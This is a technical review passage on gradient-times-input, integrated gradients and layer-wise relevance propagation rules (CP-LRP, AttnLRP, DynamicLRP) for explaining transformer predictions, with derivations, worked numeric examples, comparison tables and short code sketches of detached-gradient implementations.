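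Integrated gradients requires a baseline, and text has no obvious one, since a zero vector doesn't correspond to a word. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà replace every word with a mask token, keep the special tokens at the start and end, and take 100 steps along the line from this baseline to the input. Each step needs its own backward pass. Arras and colleagues left the method out of their comparison partly because users can't tell which baseline is best when they have no known right answer to check against.

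### GI as a relevance rule

To find out where GI goes wrong in a transformer, Ali and colleagues rewrote it so that they could inspect one layer at a time. Let $x_i$ be the numbers that enter a layer and $y_j$ the numbers that leave it. GI can score both, as $R(x_i) = x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ and $R(y_j) = y_j\,\partial f/\partial y_j$, and the chain rule connects the two:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j c_{ij}\,R(y_j), \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{x_i}{y_j}\cdot\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

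GI thus behaves like a version of LRP in which input $i$ receives a fraction $c_{ij}$ of the relevance of each output $y_j$. The layer conserves relevance if the fractions for each output add up to 1. If every layer conserves relevance, the token scores add up to the explained output.

For $y = 2x_1 + 3x_2$ at (1, 1), the fractions are 2/5 and 3/5, which add up to 1. For the product $y = x_1x_2$, each input gets all the relevance, so the total doubles. For the quotient $y = x_1/x_2$, the fractions are 1 and −1, so the total is zero.

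Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, prove the last two results in general, treating biases as inputs. Multiplying the outputs of two parts of a network that each conserve relevance doubles the total, and dividing one by the other reduces it to zero. A transformer does both, multiplying attention weights by value vectors in every attention layer and dividing by a standard deviation in every normalization layer.

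### Normalization removes almost all of the relevance

Leaving out its learned scale and offset, normalization computes

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \text{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \text{Var}(x)}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a very small constant that prevents division by zero. Ali and colleagues prove that GI then satisfies

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}(x)}{\varepsilon + \text{Var}(x)}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

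The factor in brackets is the fraction of the relevance that gets through. With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, it is about 0.00001, or one part in 100,000. It is this small because dividing by the standard deviation almost entirely cancels any change in the vector's length. Subtracting the mean loses no relevance, since that step is linear.

A two-number example shows the effect. Let $x = (3, 1)$ and take the first normalized entry as the output. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the normalized vector is (1, −1) and the output is 1. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, the output is 1 whenever the first number is larger, so small changes to either number don't affect it. The gradient is therefore (0, 0), and both GI scores are 0. Setting the second number to zero does leave the output at 1, but setting the first to zero gives the pair (0, 1) and an output of −1, a drop of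 2 that GI misses entirely.

Integrated gradients also has difficulty here. On the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the output is 1 almost everywhere and changes only very close to zero, so fifty evenly spaced samples can easily miss the change. Mehri and colleagues found that 50-step integrated gradients did not sum to the correct total in practice, and they prove that no fixed number of steps can avoid the problem.

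They also tested which operation matters most, using a method that corrects the gradient in several places and adds bias terms. On one vision transformer, removing the correction for normalization lowered the method's results by 25 to 34% in tests that delete parts of the image. Removing the correction for attention lowered them by 8 to 11%, and removing both lowered them by 14 to 20%, less than removing the normalization correction alone. The errors from the two operations evidently interact, so correcting only one may not bring a proportional benefit.

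### Attention adds a covariance term

In an attention head, each output $y_j$ is a weighted average of token vectors $x_i$, with weights that come from matching scores $q_{ij}$ between a query and the keys. Ali and colleagues write $x'_j$ for the vector that supplies the query and treat the multiplication by the value matrix as a separate linear layer. Their result for GI is

$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \text{Cov}_j(q_{:j}, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

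The covariance, calculated with the attention weights as probabilities, measures whether tokens with high matching scores have systematically different vectors from tokens with low ones. If they do, conservation fails. Ali and colleagues point out that this is likely, because the matching scores are computed from the token vectors. They state the result for centered inputs, but both terms in their derivation equal the covariance even without that assumption.

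The extra term comes from how the matching scores change when the vectors are lengthened. If every vector grows by 1%, the weighted average also grows by 1% with the weights held fixed, which gives the first term on the right. But each matching score is a product of a query and a key, so it grows by about 2%, which gives the factor of 2 in front of the covariance. This growth sharpens the softmax and pulls the average towards the tokens that already matched best.

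Suppose two tokens have the single-number vectors 1 and −1, and the query is 1. The matching scores are 1 and −1, the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is $0.88 - 0.12 = 0.76$. GI assigns 1.09 and 0.09 to the two tokens and 0.42 to the query. The total is 1.60, more than twice the output. The second token's value lowers the average, but its score is slightly positive because making the token more negative would reduce its attention weight enough to raise the output.

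The extra term can be positive or negative and differs between heads. Ali and colleagues conclude that GI can give some heads too much influence over the scores and others too little.

### Comparing the sums with the outputs

Ali and colleagues checked how much this matters in two trained models. One was a transformer that classified SST-2 film reviews as positive or negative. The other was a Graphormer, a transformer for graphs, which recognized handwritten MNIST digits after each image was converted into a graph of connected patches. For every example, they compared the model's output with the sum of the attribution scores.

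The GI sums were far from the outputs on both datasets. On MNIST the two were almost anticorrelated, with higher outputs tending to go with lower sums. This is surprising if the scores are shares of the output, but less so if the sum is the effect of lengthening all the embeddings, because that effect need not be large when the output is large.

Ali and colleagues propose CP-LRP, which holds the attention weights and normalization factors constant. The sums of its attributions followed the outputs much more closely, with small gaps that the researchers explained by biases.

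Mehri and colleagues obtained a very different result on seven vision transformers with 100 images. They measured the gap between the output and the sum of the scores:

| Method | Average gap | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| GI | 8.3 | 1.3 to 13.6 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 6.2 | 4.0 to 8.5 |
| CP-LRP | 216.1 | 7.8 to 1,233.1 |

CP-LRP had a larger gap than GI on all of the models, so Ali and colleagues' check on two small models doesn't show that CP-LRP conserves the output in general. Biases and smooth activation functions are the likely causes, because a version of Mehri and colleagues' method that corrects the activations and scores the biases had a gap of zero.

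GI's small gap is not much of an achievement, though, because a method that gave every input a score of zero would have a gap equal to the size of the output. GI scores that have mostly vanished in the normalization layers would leave about the same gap, while a method that keeps the relevance but adds errors at each layer can have a much larger one.

### Which vector counts as the input

In most transformers, only part of the relevance is lost at a normalization layer, because a residual connection carries the rest around it. But some models normalize the embeddings before the first layer, where no residual connection bypasses the normalization. Hugging Face's *modeling bert*, a widely used implementation of BERT, adds vectors for each token's word, its position and the segment of text it belongs to, then normalizes the sum. Anyone who applies GI to BERT has to decide which of these vectors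 to call the input.

The following derivation, which extends Ali and colleagues' result on normalization, shows how much the choice matters. Let $e_t$ be the sum of the three vectors and $n_t$ the normalized vector, with a learned offset $\beta$. The rest of the network receives $n_t$ and has no other access to $e_t$. Multiplying $e_t$ by $k$ and taking the rate of change at $k = 1$ gives

$$e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} f = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \text{Var}(e_t)}\;(n_t - \beta)\cdot\nabla_{n_t} f$$

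The right-hand side is the score of the normalized vector, excluding its offset, multiplied by a tiny fraction. The BERT implementation in Docs.rs' *rust-bert 0.17.0* sets $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-12}$. Even if the variance of the embedding were only 0.001, the fraction would be about one in a billion. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has a rounding error of roughly one part in ten million, so the computed scores would be mostly rounding error, and ranking tokens by them would be pointless. This applies to every token, sentence and explained output.

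Leaving out the position doesn't give a cleaner answer. The scores of the word, position and segment vectors must add up to almost zero, so whatever the word vector gets, the other two get the opposite. Suppose a token has the word vector (2, 0, 1) and the position vector (1, 2, 0), with no segment vector, and that the output is the first entry of the normalized sum. The gradient with respect to the sum is (0.20, −0.41, 0.20), and GI gives the following scores:

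| Vector treated as the input | GI score |
|---|---|
| Word vector, (2, 0, 1) | 0.61 |
| Position vector, (1, 2, 0) | −0.61 |
| Their sum, (3, 2, 1) | 0 |
| The normalized sum, (1.22, 0, −1.22) | 1.22 |

All four scores describe the same token in the same network. A researcher who used an unsigned version of GI would miss the problem. For the sum, the three products are 0.61, −0.82 and 0.20, which nearly cancel when added, but the vector of products has length 1.04.

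The scores no longer vanish if the input embedding is taken to be the vector that enters the first layer, after the normalization. Ali and colleagues describe their inputs as the position-encoded vectors present in the first layer, which fits this choice. Conservation still fails, because BERT, like the original transformer, normalizes again after each residual addition. If the attention weights stayed fixed and there were no biases, lengthening all the vectors that enter the first layer by the same factor would lengthen the result of the first attention block by that factor, and the next normalization would remove the change. The sum of the GI scores therefore reflects only the effects of biases and of changing attention weights. Single tokens can still have large scores, because lengthening one vector changes its weight relative to the others.

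GPT-2 and Llama don't normalize the embeddings on the residual path, so the scores don't collapse in the same way. But both normalize a copy of each embedding before the first attention layer uses it. Lengthening the embedding of "grandma" has practically no effect on that copy, or therefore on what other positions take from "grandma" in the first layer. Its GI score comes only from the vector that continues along its residual path, which later layers use after it has mixed with other information. The score therefore omits anything the model does with a word only in its first attention layer.

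### Could a score of zero be correct?

A defender of GI could answer that the score is correct, because the gradient at (3, 1) is zero and small changes to the input don't change the normalized entry. On this view, GI measures sensitivity to small changes, and requiring the scores to add up to 1 judges it by a different meaning of attribution, in which the scores divide the output among the inputs.

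Srinivas and Fleuret give this defense some support. They prove that, for functions made of linear pieces, no method can in general give scores that stay the same throughout each piece and also let us recover the output. This is because a linear function of $D$ inputs has $D$ slopes and one constant, and $D$ scores can't represent $D + 1$ numbers.

Conservation can also produce scores that look wrong locally. In one example, the output is $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both exceed 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives scores of 10 and 6 at (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). The second input therefore appears more important at (1.5, 1.5), although the output is three times as sensitive to the first input at both points. Gradient times input keeps this three-to-one ratio, giving 12 and 4 at the first point and 4.5 and 1.5 at the second.

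A similar disagreement exists about the parts of a network. When a component is removed, the normalization divides by a smaller number, which amplifies what remains. According to *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), ordinary gradients include this compensation and therefore underestimate the component's importance. That is true if "importance" means the component's direct contribution. But an estimate of the effect of removing the component should include the compensation, since it is part of that effect.

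A failure of conservation alone therefore doesn't prove that GI is unfaithful. Mehri and colleagues found that CP-LRP had a larger conservation gap than GI on all seven vision models, but still did better on average when they deleted the highest-scoring parts of the image. Ali and colleagues also found that GI ranked words in SST-2 reviews better than chance, even though its scores had incorrect sums.

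The defense works only for the local question. At (3, 1), removing the first number lowers the output by 2, so a score of zero is wrong about the effect of removal, even if we don't require conservation. For BERT's unnormalized embeddings, a score near zero correctly indicates that making the vector for "terrible" 1% longer would change nothing, but few people who look at a heat map want to know about a vector's length. The score doesn't measure what would happen if the review contained a mask token or the word "wonderful" instead, since either would also change the vector's direction.

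The loss is also more serious because it is uneven. If every token's score were multiplied by the same small number, their order would stay the same and a user could rescale them. But a transformer has many routes from a token to the output, and GI treats them differently. It discards what passes through a normalization layer directly from the embedding, keeps what travels along the residual path, and inflates or shrinks what depends on attention weights. Two words with equal effects on the output can thus get very different scores because their information took different routes.

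## Relevance propagation with attention weights and normalization held constant

GI loses or inflates relevance in attention and normalization layers because it distributes relevance using each operation's derivative. LRP instead allows a different rule for each operation. CP-LRP uses the simplest rule for these two layers, treating the attention weights and normalization factors as constants.

### Sharing the output backward

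LRP starts from the output being explained, for example a logit of 5, and divides it among the numbers that entered the last layer, in proportion to how much each contributed. It then divides each of those amounts among the numbers that entered the previous layer, and continues until it reaches the input embeddings. A number that feeds into several others receives a share from each of them.

For a linear layer that computes $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$, the usual choice in language models is the ε-rule:

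$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

Ignoring ε, the fraction is the share of $z_j$ that came from $x_i$. The small number ε prevents division by zero and is unrelated to the constant of the same name in normalization layers. For activation functions such as ReLU, LRP uses the identity rule, which passes relevance through unchanged because there is only one input to receive it.

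A network with two hidden units illustrates the procedure. Let $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $f = 2h_1 - h_2$. At $(x_1, x_2) = (2, 1)$, the hidden units have values 3 and 1, and the output is 5. Their relevances are their contributions to the output, 6 and −1. Two thirds of $h_1$ comes from $x_1$ and one third from $x_2$, so its relevance of 6 splits into 4 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. Since $h_2$ is 2 − 1, its relevance of −1 splits into −2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. The total relevances are therefore 2 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$, which sum to the output of 5. GI gives the same scores here, as it does in any network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU.

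Shares can become very large when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 10 and −9.9 to a neuron with a relevance of 1, their shares are 100 and −99. Setting ε to 0.01 reduces these to about 91 and −90, but about 9% of the relevance disappears. Arras and colleagues note that the value of ε is somewhat arbitrary and that it matters most when the denominator is small.

Biases absorb relevance too. Suppose two inputs contribute 4 and −1 to a neuron, the bias adds 1, and the neuron's relevance equals its value of 4. The inputs get 4 and −1, and the remaining 1 stays with the bias. If the bias is negative, the inputs get more relevance in total than the neuron had. Bach and colleagues conserved total relevance by treating each bias as an extra neuron with a constant value of 1, but that neuron is not a token, so the token scores still don't add up to the logit. Arras and colleagues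 suggest checking code by setting every bias in the model to zero, after which the scores should sum exactly to the new logit.

### The rules for attention and normalization

In the weighted average $y_j = \sum_i p_{ij} x_i$ that an attention head computes, Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights $p_{ij}$ as if they were the fixed weights of a linear layer, and apply the ε-rule without ε in each dimension:

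$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,p_{i'j}}\,R(y_j)$$

In the earlier example, where two tokens have the vectors 1 and −1 and the output is 0.76, CP-LRP gives the tokens scores of 0.88 and −0.12, which add up to the output. It gives the query a score of zero. GI gave the tokens scores of 1.09 and 0.09.

The two methods give the second token scores of opposite sign, and each sign matches the effect of a different way of removing the token. If we mask the token so that it receives no attention, the output rises from 0.76 to 1, which is consistent with CP-LRP's negative score. If we set its vector to zero instead, it still receives 27% of the attention and the output falls slightly, to 0.73, which is consistent with GI's positive score.

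For normalization, Ali and colleagues hold the standard deviation constant. This makes the whole layer linear, and the same rule gives

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - \frac{1}{N})}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,(\delta_{i'j} - \frac{1}{N})}\,R(y_j)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Ali and colleagues define $N$ as the number of tokens in the sequence. But ordinary LayerNorm averages over the dimensions of one token's vector, so anyone coding the formula for BERT or GPT-2 should set $N$ to the vector's length, such as 768. Otherwise the rule would mix relevance between tokens at a step where the model mixes nothing. With RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract a mean, every number simply keeps its relevance.

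This rule gives usable scores for the pair $x = (3, 1)$, where GI gave two zeros. With the standard deviation fixed at 1, the explained output, which is the first normalized entry, becomes

$$x_1 - \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} = 0.5x_1 - 0.5x_2$$

The scores are therefore 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the output of 1. The real removal effects were 2 and 0. Each CP-LRP score is off by 0.5 because removing a number changes the real standard deviation.

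*AttnLRP* derives the constant-scale rule from a Taylor expansion around the zero vector instead of the actual input. At zero, a small change to one entry has no first-order effect on the divisor, so each output's relevance goes back to the matching input alone. This derivation places the rule in a general framework, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness. With a variance of 1 and a normalization constant of $10^{-6}$, the expansion overestimates the layer's output by a factor of about 1,000. The rule discards the estimate's size and keeps only the matching between inputs and outputs.

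### Getting the scores from an ordinary backward pass

Nobody has to program these fractions. Ali and colleagues point out that GI produces the same scores if the program detaches the attention weights and standard deviations, which means using their values as usual but telling backpropagation to treat them as constants. In simplified code:

```
def attention(q, k, v):
    weights = softmax(q @ transpose(k) / sqrt(d))
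    return detach(weights) @ v

def layer_norm(x):
    scale = sqrt(variance(x) + eps)
    return (x - mean(x)) / detach(scale) * gamma + beta

def activation(z):                  # for z = 0, return 0
    return z * detach(g(z) / z)

f = explained_output(model(e))      # same value as before
backward(f)
score[t] = sum(e[t] * gradient(e[t]))
```

The code also avoids the confusion over $N$, because it uses whatever mean the model's own layer computes.

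Arras and colleagues supply the full set of proofs, which work backward one layer at a time. At the output, GI gives $f$ times the derivative of $f$ with respect to itself, which is 1. The starting relevance is therefore $f$, as in LRP. Now suppose the two methods agree on the outputs of a linear layer, so that $R_j = z_j g_j$, where $g_j$ is the gradient at $z_j$. By the chain rule, the gradient at $x_i$ is $\sum_j w_{ij} g_j$. Multiplying by $x_i$ and replacing $g_j$ with $R_j / z_j$ gives

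$$x_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,g_j = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

If gradient-times-input and relevance propagation agree on a linear layer's outputs, they also agree on its inputs when the ε-rule is used with ε set to zero. Detaching the attention weights and normalization factors from the gradient makes each attention average and normalization layer linear without changing its output, so the same result applies to them. Computing gradient times input avoids the ε-rule's division, so it needs no ε and loses no relevance by adding one.

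The detached version is also slightly faster than plain GI because backpropagation goes through fewer paths. On SST-2 film reviews, Ali and colleagues measured an average of 0.012 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.017 for GI.

### The activation functions that early versions left out

The last function in the code implements the identity rule. ReLU doesn't need it, because its ordinary gradient already passes relevance through unchanged. But BERT and GPT-2 use GELU, and Llama uses SiLU, which are smooth curves that dip slightly below zero for negative inputs. SiLU multiplies $z$ by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with $z$. The ordinary gradient of SiLU changes relevance considerably:

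| Input $z$ | SiLU($z$) | Fraction of relevance passed on by the ordinary gradient | By the identity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.27 | 1 |
| −1 | −0.27 | 0.27 | 1 |
| −2 | −0.24 | −0.76 | 1 |

At −2, the ordinary gradient even reverses the sign. Every layer has a feed-forward block containing thousands of these functions, so the errors could accumulate.

According to Arras and colleagues, early implementations, including the one by Ali and colleagues, used LRP rules only in the attention blocks and the ordinary gradient for the activation functions. They credit Eberle and colleagues with the first implementation for a complete transformer, in 2023. The name CP-LRP can therefore refer to scores computed with or without an LRP rule for the activation functions, and a result for one version may not hold for the other.

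### Software

For years, LRP depended on specialized toolboxes that replaced the backward computation of every layer. Arras and colleagues wrote a smaller toolbox, LRPx, which changes only the nonlinear operations and leaves the rest to automatic differentiation. They compared it with LXT, the toolbox released with *AttnLRP*, on up to 1,000 sentences and two types of GPU. LRPx was 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast on BERT and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B. These timings are for the AttnLRP rules, which are also implemented by detaching terms from the gradient computation.

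LXT has since made this approach its standard version. It keeps the explicit version, which it describes as slow, for study and debugging. LXT's license permits free use only for personal and scientific purposes, because LRP is patented. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) also uses the modified gradient to trace the failures of large language models on realistic benchmarks, and extends it to connections between hidden layers.

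These tools still need a patch for each model family. LXT's list of supported models covers Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers. It marks Qwen 3 as experimental because the scores are skewed toward the first token. A patch that runs without errors may therefore still give doubtful scores.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) presents DynamicLRP, a method meant to remove the need for patches. Deep learning software records every calculation as a graph of basic operations, such as additions and matrix products, and DynamicLRP attaches a relevance rule to each type of operation instead of each type of layer. With rules for 47 operation types, it covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including Whisper, a speech model, and Mamba, a language model without attention.

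The graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients. The derivative of $a + b$ is 1 for both terms, so the software doesn't keep $a$ and $b$, but a relevance rule needs both to divide relevance between them. When values are missing, DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder, called a promise, and continues down the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute them. It then passes on the delayed relevance. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP completed 9.74 iterations per second, compared with 6.02 for AttnLRP and about 60 for GI. It used 1.6 GB of memory, compared with 0.96 GB for AttnLRP. In this test, DynamicLRP skipped the softmax in attention, so queries and keys got no relevance, as in CP-LRP.

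Coverage means only that a rule exists for an operation. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance among the terms in proportion to their absolute values. Bach and colleagues' counterexample applies to this rule, because it gives a positive score to a term that lowered the output, whereas the detach method gives that term a negative score. Every residual connection in a transformer is an addition, so the choice of rule could affect scores throughout the network.

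### A token that only steers attention

The main drawback of holding attention weights constant is that queries and keys get no relevance, as You and colleagues also note. A token that matters only because it directs attention to other tokens can therefore score zero.

Suppose the input is "Ann red, Bob blue, Bob" and the model should continue with "blue". The output to explain is the logit of "blue" minus the logit of "red", and a single attention head at the last position computes this difference. The value is 1 at "blue" and −1 at "red". An earlier layer has copied each name into the key of the color next to it, giving "blue" a key of 2 and "red" a key of −2. The final name supplies the query, which is 1 for "Bob" and −1 for "Ann".

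With "Bob" at the end, the matching scores are 2 for "blue" and −2 for "red", which gives attention weights of 0.982 and 0.018. The output is 0.982 − 0.018 = 0.964. CP-LRP gives "blue" a score of 0.982, "red" a score of −0.018 and every name a score of zero. Replacing the last word with "Ann" changes the output to −0.964 and the answer to "red", so the final name decides the answer even though its score is zero. The scores still add up to the output, so checking conservation would not reveal the problem.

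GI does only a little better. It gives the final name an attribution of 0.14, although setting the query to zero would lower the output by 0.964. The softmax is nearly saturated, so a small change to the query barely affects the attention weights.

In a real transformer, a score of exactly zero is probably rare, because a name usually also affects the output through value vectors and the residual path. The name's score then reflects only those effects. A user who sees a small positive score cannot tell whether the name also redirected most of the attention.

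### The case for and against explaining a partly frozen model

With the attention weights, standard deviations and activation ratios held constant, the network is a linear function of its input embeddings plus a constant from the biases. GI is exact for such a function. In this frozen copy of the model, zeroing the embedding of "grandma" lowers the output by exactly its score, and zeroing several embeddings lowers it by the sum of their scores. The copy also gives the same output as the real model on the original sentence. CP-LRP is therefore completely faithful to the copy, and the disagreement is about whether the copy's behavior is a good enough guide to the model's.

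Defenders of this approach can say that people often want to know what information the model combined, given its attention weights. In "Ann red, Bob blue, Bob", the content of the answer came from "blue". Ali and colleagues note that earlier work on recurrent networks justified the same treatment for gates, which control how much of a signal passes through. The approach also remains common. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists DAVE, a new method for vision transformers, among those that fix the attention weights and normalization statistics and send relevance only through the values.

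There is also evidence that freezing the attention weights can bring scores closer to the effects of removing tokens. You et al. masked one token at a time in BERT and compared the change in the logit with the token's score. On SST film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, which freezes the weights, and 0.22 for AttnLRP, which also passes relevance to queries and keys. The model recomputed its attention after every removal, so the comparison didn't favor frozen weights by design. They suggest that the usual way of passing relevance back through the softmax estimates the effect poorly when removing a token changes the weights a lot. Freezing the weights helped most in the middle and later layers. However, a correlation of 0.52 still leaves large disagreements, the two methods were nearly tied on the longer IMDB reviews, and BERT was the only full transformer in the study.

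*AttnLRP* objects that stopping relevance at the softmax avoids the problem of explaining attention instead of solving it. Stopping there also means CP-LRP can't be used to study neurons in the query and key layers, since they all get zero relevance. This seriously limits its use for explaining why a model attended to one word and not another.

Freezing also requires choosing which factor of a product is the gate. For $x_1x_2$ at (2, 3), the scores are 0 and 6 if $x_1$ is the gate, and 6 and 0 if $x_2$ is. In attention, treating the weights as the gate seems natural because they are positive and sum to 1. The feed-forward blocks in Llama also multiply two vectors, but both are computed from the same input, so the choice is harder to justify there. The case for holding the standard deviation constant is stronger, because GI loses almost all the relevance in a normalization layer. In Ali and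 colleagues' removal tests, the normalization rule alone also improved results much more than the attention rule alone.

The objection matters most when someone uses a low score as evidence that a word had no influence. Ali and colleagues applied CP-LRP to DistilBERT, a small version of BERT trained to classify film reviews, to see how names affected its predictions. They found similar scores for male and female names overall, but "lee" and "barry" pushed strongly toward a positive classification, and "saddam hussein" and "castro" toward a negative one. These scores leave out any effect a name has by making the model attend more to "brilliant" or "dull" elsewhere in the review, so the similar averages can't rule out gender bias, though the high scores are reasonable leads for an audit. Swapping the names and running the model again would capture that effect. Ali and colleagues avoided testing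 names in template sentences because unfamiliar inputs can make predictions unstable, but swapping names within real reviews would reduce that risk.

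## Relevance propagation through attention weights and positions

In "Ann red, Bob blue, Bob", CP-LRP gives the final name a score of zero because no relevance reaches the queries and keys. AttnLRP sends relevance there too, so unlike CP-LRP, it needs rules for products in which both factors depend on the input and for the softmax that turns matching scores into attention weights.

### Shares from a straight-line approximation

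*AttnLRP* derives its rules from Deep Taylor Decomposition, which replaces each operation with a linear approximation around a reference point:

$$f_j(x) = \sum_i J_{ji}\,x_i + b_j$$

Here $J_{ji}$ is the slope of output $j$ with respect to input $i$, and the bias $b_j$ is whatever the slopes leave unexplained, including the error of the approximation. Multiplying both sides by $R_j/f_j$ turns each term into a share of the output's relevance:

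$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = J_{ji}\,x_i\,\frac{R_j}{f_j}, \qquad R_{b \leftarrow j} = b_j\,\frac{R_j}{f_j}$$

Gradient times input (GI) uses the actual input as the reference point and leaves the bias's share of the relevance with the bias. Other rules use a different reference point or redistribute the bias's share to the inputs. AttnLRP leaves relevance with the bias only if the operation's output is nonzero when all its inputs are zero. Softmax meets this condition because zero inputs give each of $N$ tokens a weight of $1/N$. Products and normalization output zero when their inputs are zero, so all the relevance goes to their inputs.

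For normalization, this leads to the identity rule, which gives the same result as CP-LRP's constant standard deviation.

### Splitting a product equally

For $x_1x_2$ at (2, 3), the slopes are 3 and 2, so each input contributes 6 to the linear approximation. These contributions total 12, but the output is 6, so the bias is −6. Dividing the bias equally between the inputs leaves each with 3, half of the output. *AttnLRP* shows that Shapley values with a baseline of zero give the same answer, and that in a product of $N$ factors, each factor gets $1/N$ of the relevance.

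In attention, the output for query position $j$ and dimension $p$ is a sum of products, $O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji}V_{ip}$, where $A$ holds the attention weights and $V$ the values. AttnLRP first divides the relevance among the terms of the sum with the ε-rule, then halves each term's share between its two factors. The weight $A_{ji}$ gets

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\,R(O_{jp})$$

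The value $V_{ip}$ gets the same expression, summed over the query positions $j$ instead of the dimensions $p$. The 2 in the denominator preserves the total relevance. Without it, the weights and the values would each receive the full relevance, and every attention layer would double the sum. AttnLRP uses the same rule for the product of queries and keys.

### The softmax rule

Let $x_i$ be the matching scores and $s_i$ the attention weights that softmax computes from them. The slope of $s_j$ with respect to $x_i$ is $s_j(1 - s_i)$ if $i = j$ and $-s_js_i$ otherwise. Putting these slopes into the formula for $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ cancels $s_j$, and adding up the shares from all the outputs gives

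$$R(x_i) = x_i\Big(R(s_i) - s_i\sum_j R(s_j)\Big)$$

The bracket is the difference between the relevance that weight $i$ received and what it would have received if the total were divided in proportion to the attention weights. If every token has the same value vector, redirecting attention changes nothing, the relevance is proportional to the weights, and the bracket is zero for every token.

In "Ann red, Bob blue, Bob", where the matching scores are 2 and −2 and the output is 0.964, the product rule gives half of the output, 0.482, to the weights: 0.491 to the weight on "blue" and −0.009 to the weight on "red". The softmax rule then gives the two matching scores 0.035 each. The other 0.411 stays with the bias. Finally, each matching score splits its relevance between the query and a key:

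| Part of the attention head | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | GI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at "blue" | 0.982 | 0.491 | 0.982 |
| Value at "red" | −0.018 | −0.009 | −0.018 |
| Query, from the final "Bob" | 0 | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| Key at "blue" | 0 | 0.018 | 0.071 |
| Key at "red" | 0 | 0.018 | 0.071 |
| Total | 0.964 | 0.553 | 1.247 |

The final name now has a positive score, so a user can see that it mattered. But the score is small for a word that decides the answer, because the nearly saturated softmax assigns most of the weights' relevance to the bias. With a weaker query of 0.25, softmax passes on 85% of the relevance instead of 15%, but the query's score is still only 0.098, about a fifth of the 0.462 drop caused by setting the query to zero.

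### Why forcing conservation produces enormous scores

*AttnLRP* counts relevance absorbed by the bias as conserved, following Bach and colleagues' treatment of biases as extra neurons. Arras and colleagues state outright that the softmax step doesn't conserve relevance between its inputs and outputs, though they accept the bias as a justification for this. Earlier versions of LRP for transformers assigned all the relevance to the inputs. In 2021, Voita and colleagues divided the bias's share equally among the inputs, while Chefer and colleagues passed each weight's relevance straight to its matching score.

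Both rules can give relevance to a matching score of zero, which can produce very large relevances at the next step. Suppose the query is (1, 1) and the key is (1, −1), so the matching score is 1 − 1 = 0, and the softmax step has given it a relevance of 0.1. The next rule splits this relevance between the terms 1 and −1 by dividing each term by their sum, which is zero, plus a small constant ε. If ε is one millionth, the terms get relevances of 100,000 and −100,000. Other layers can enlarge these numbers further.

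AttnLRP's softmax rule avoids this because it multiplies by $x_i$. A matching score of zero gets no relevance, and when the next rule divides by $x_i$, the two factors cancel.

A third option is to leave out the bias and divide by the linear part alone, but this can reverse signs. In the example above, the weight on "red" is 0.018, but its linear part is −0.071. If all the matching scores are equal, the linear part is zero and the division fails again.

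*AttnLRP* compares four treatments of softmax on Llama 2-7B, using a Wikipedia passage about Mount Everest and a question about how high climbers got in 1922. The model has written "8," and correctly predicts "3" as the next token. With AttnLRP or CP-LRP, the scores lie between −4 and 4. With either of the rules that force conservation, the scores range from about $-10^{15}$ to $10^{15}$, which makes them unusable, and the heat maps look like random noise. AttnLRP scores the correct token highest, whereas CP-LRP concentrates on the token that marks the start of the text. This contrast between AttnLRP and CP-LRP relies on one passage and on a judgment about which words should matter.

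### The cost of the equal split

Arras and colleagues prove that AttnLRP, like CP-LRP, is GI on a modified backward pass. The softmax rule turns out to be ordinary GI for that layer, so it needs no change. For a product, the program detaches half of the result:

```
def half(product):
    return 0.5 * product + detach(0.5 * product)

def attention(q, k, v):
    scores = half(q @ transpose(k)) / sqrt(d)
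    return half(softmax(scores) @ v)
```

The output stays the same, but the gradient halves at each product. This is why, in the table, AttnLRP's scores for the values are half of GI's, and its scores for the query and keys, whose gradients pass through two products, are a quarter of GI's.

AttnLRP's equal split of relevance between values and attention weights has a drawback when the weights don't affect the output. If every value is 1, the head outputs 1 whatever the attention weights are. CP-LRP gives the values a relevance of 1. AttnLRP gives them 0.5 and sends the other 0.5 to the weights, where the softmax bias absorbs all of it, so the scores account for only half of the output even though all of it came from the values.

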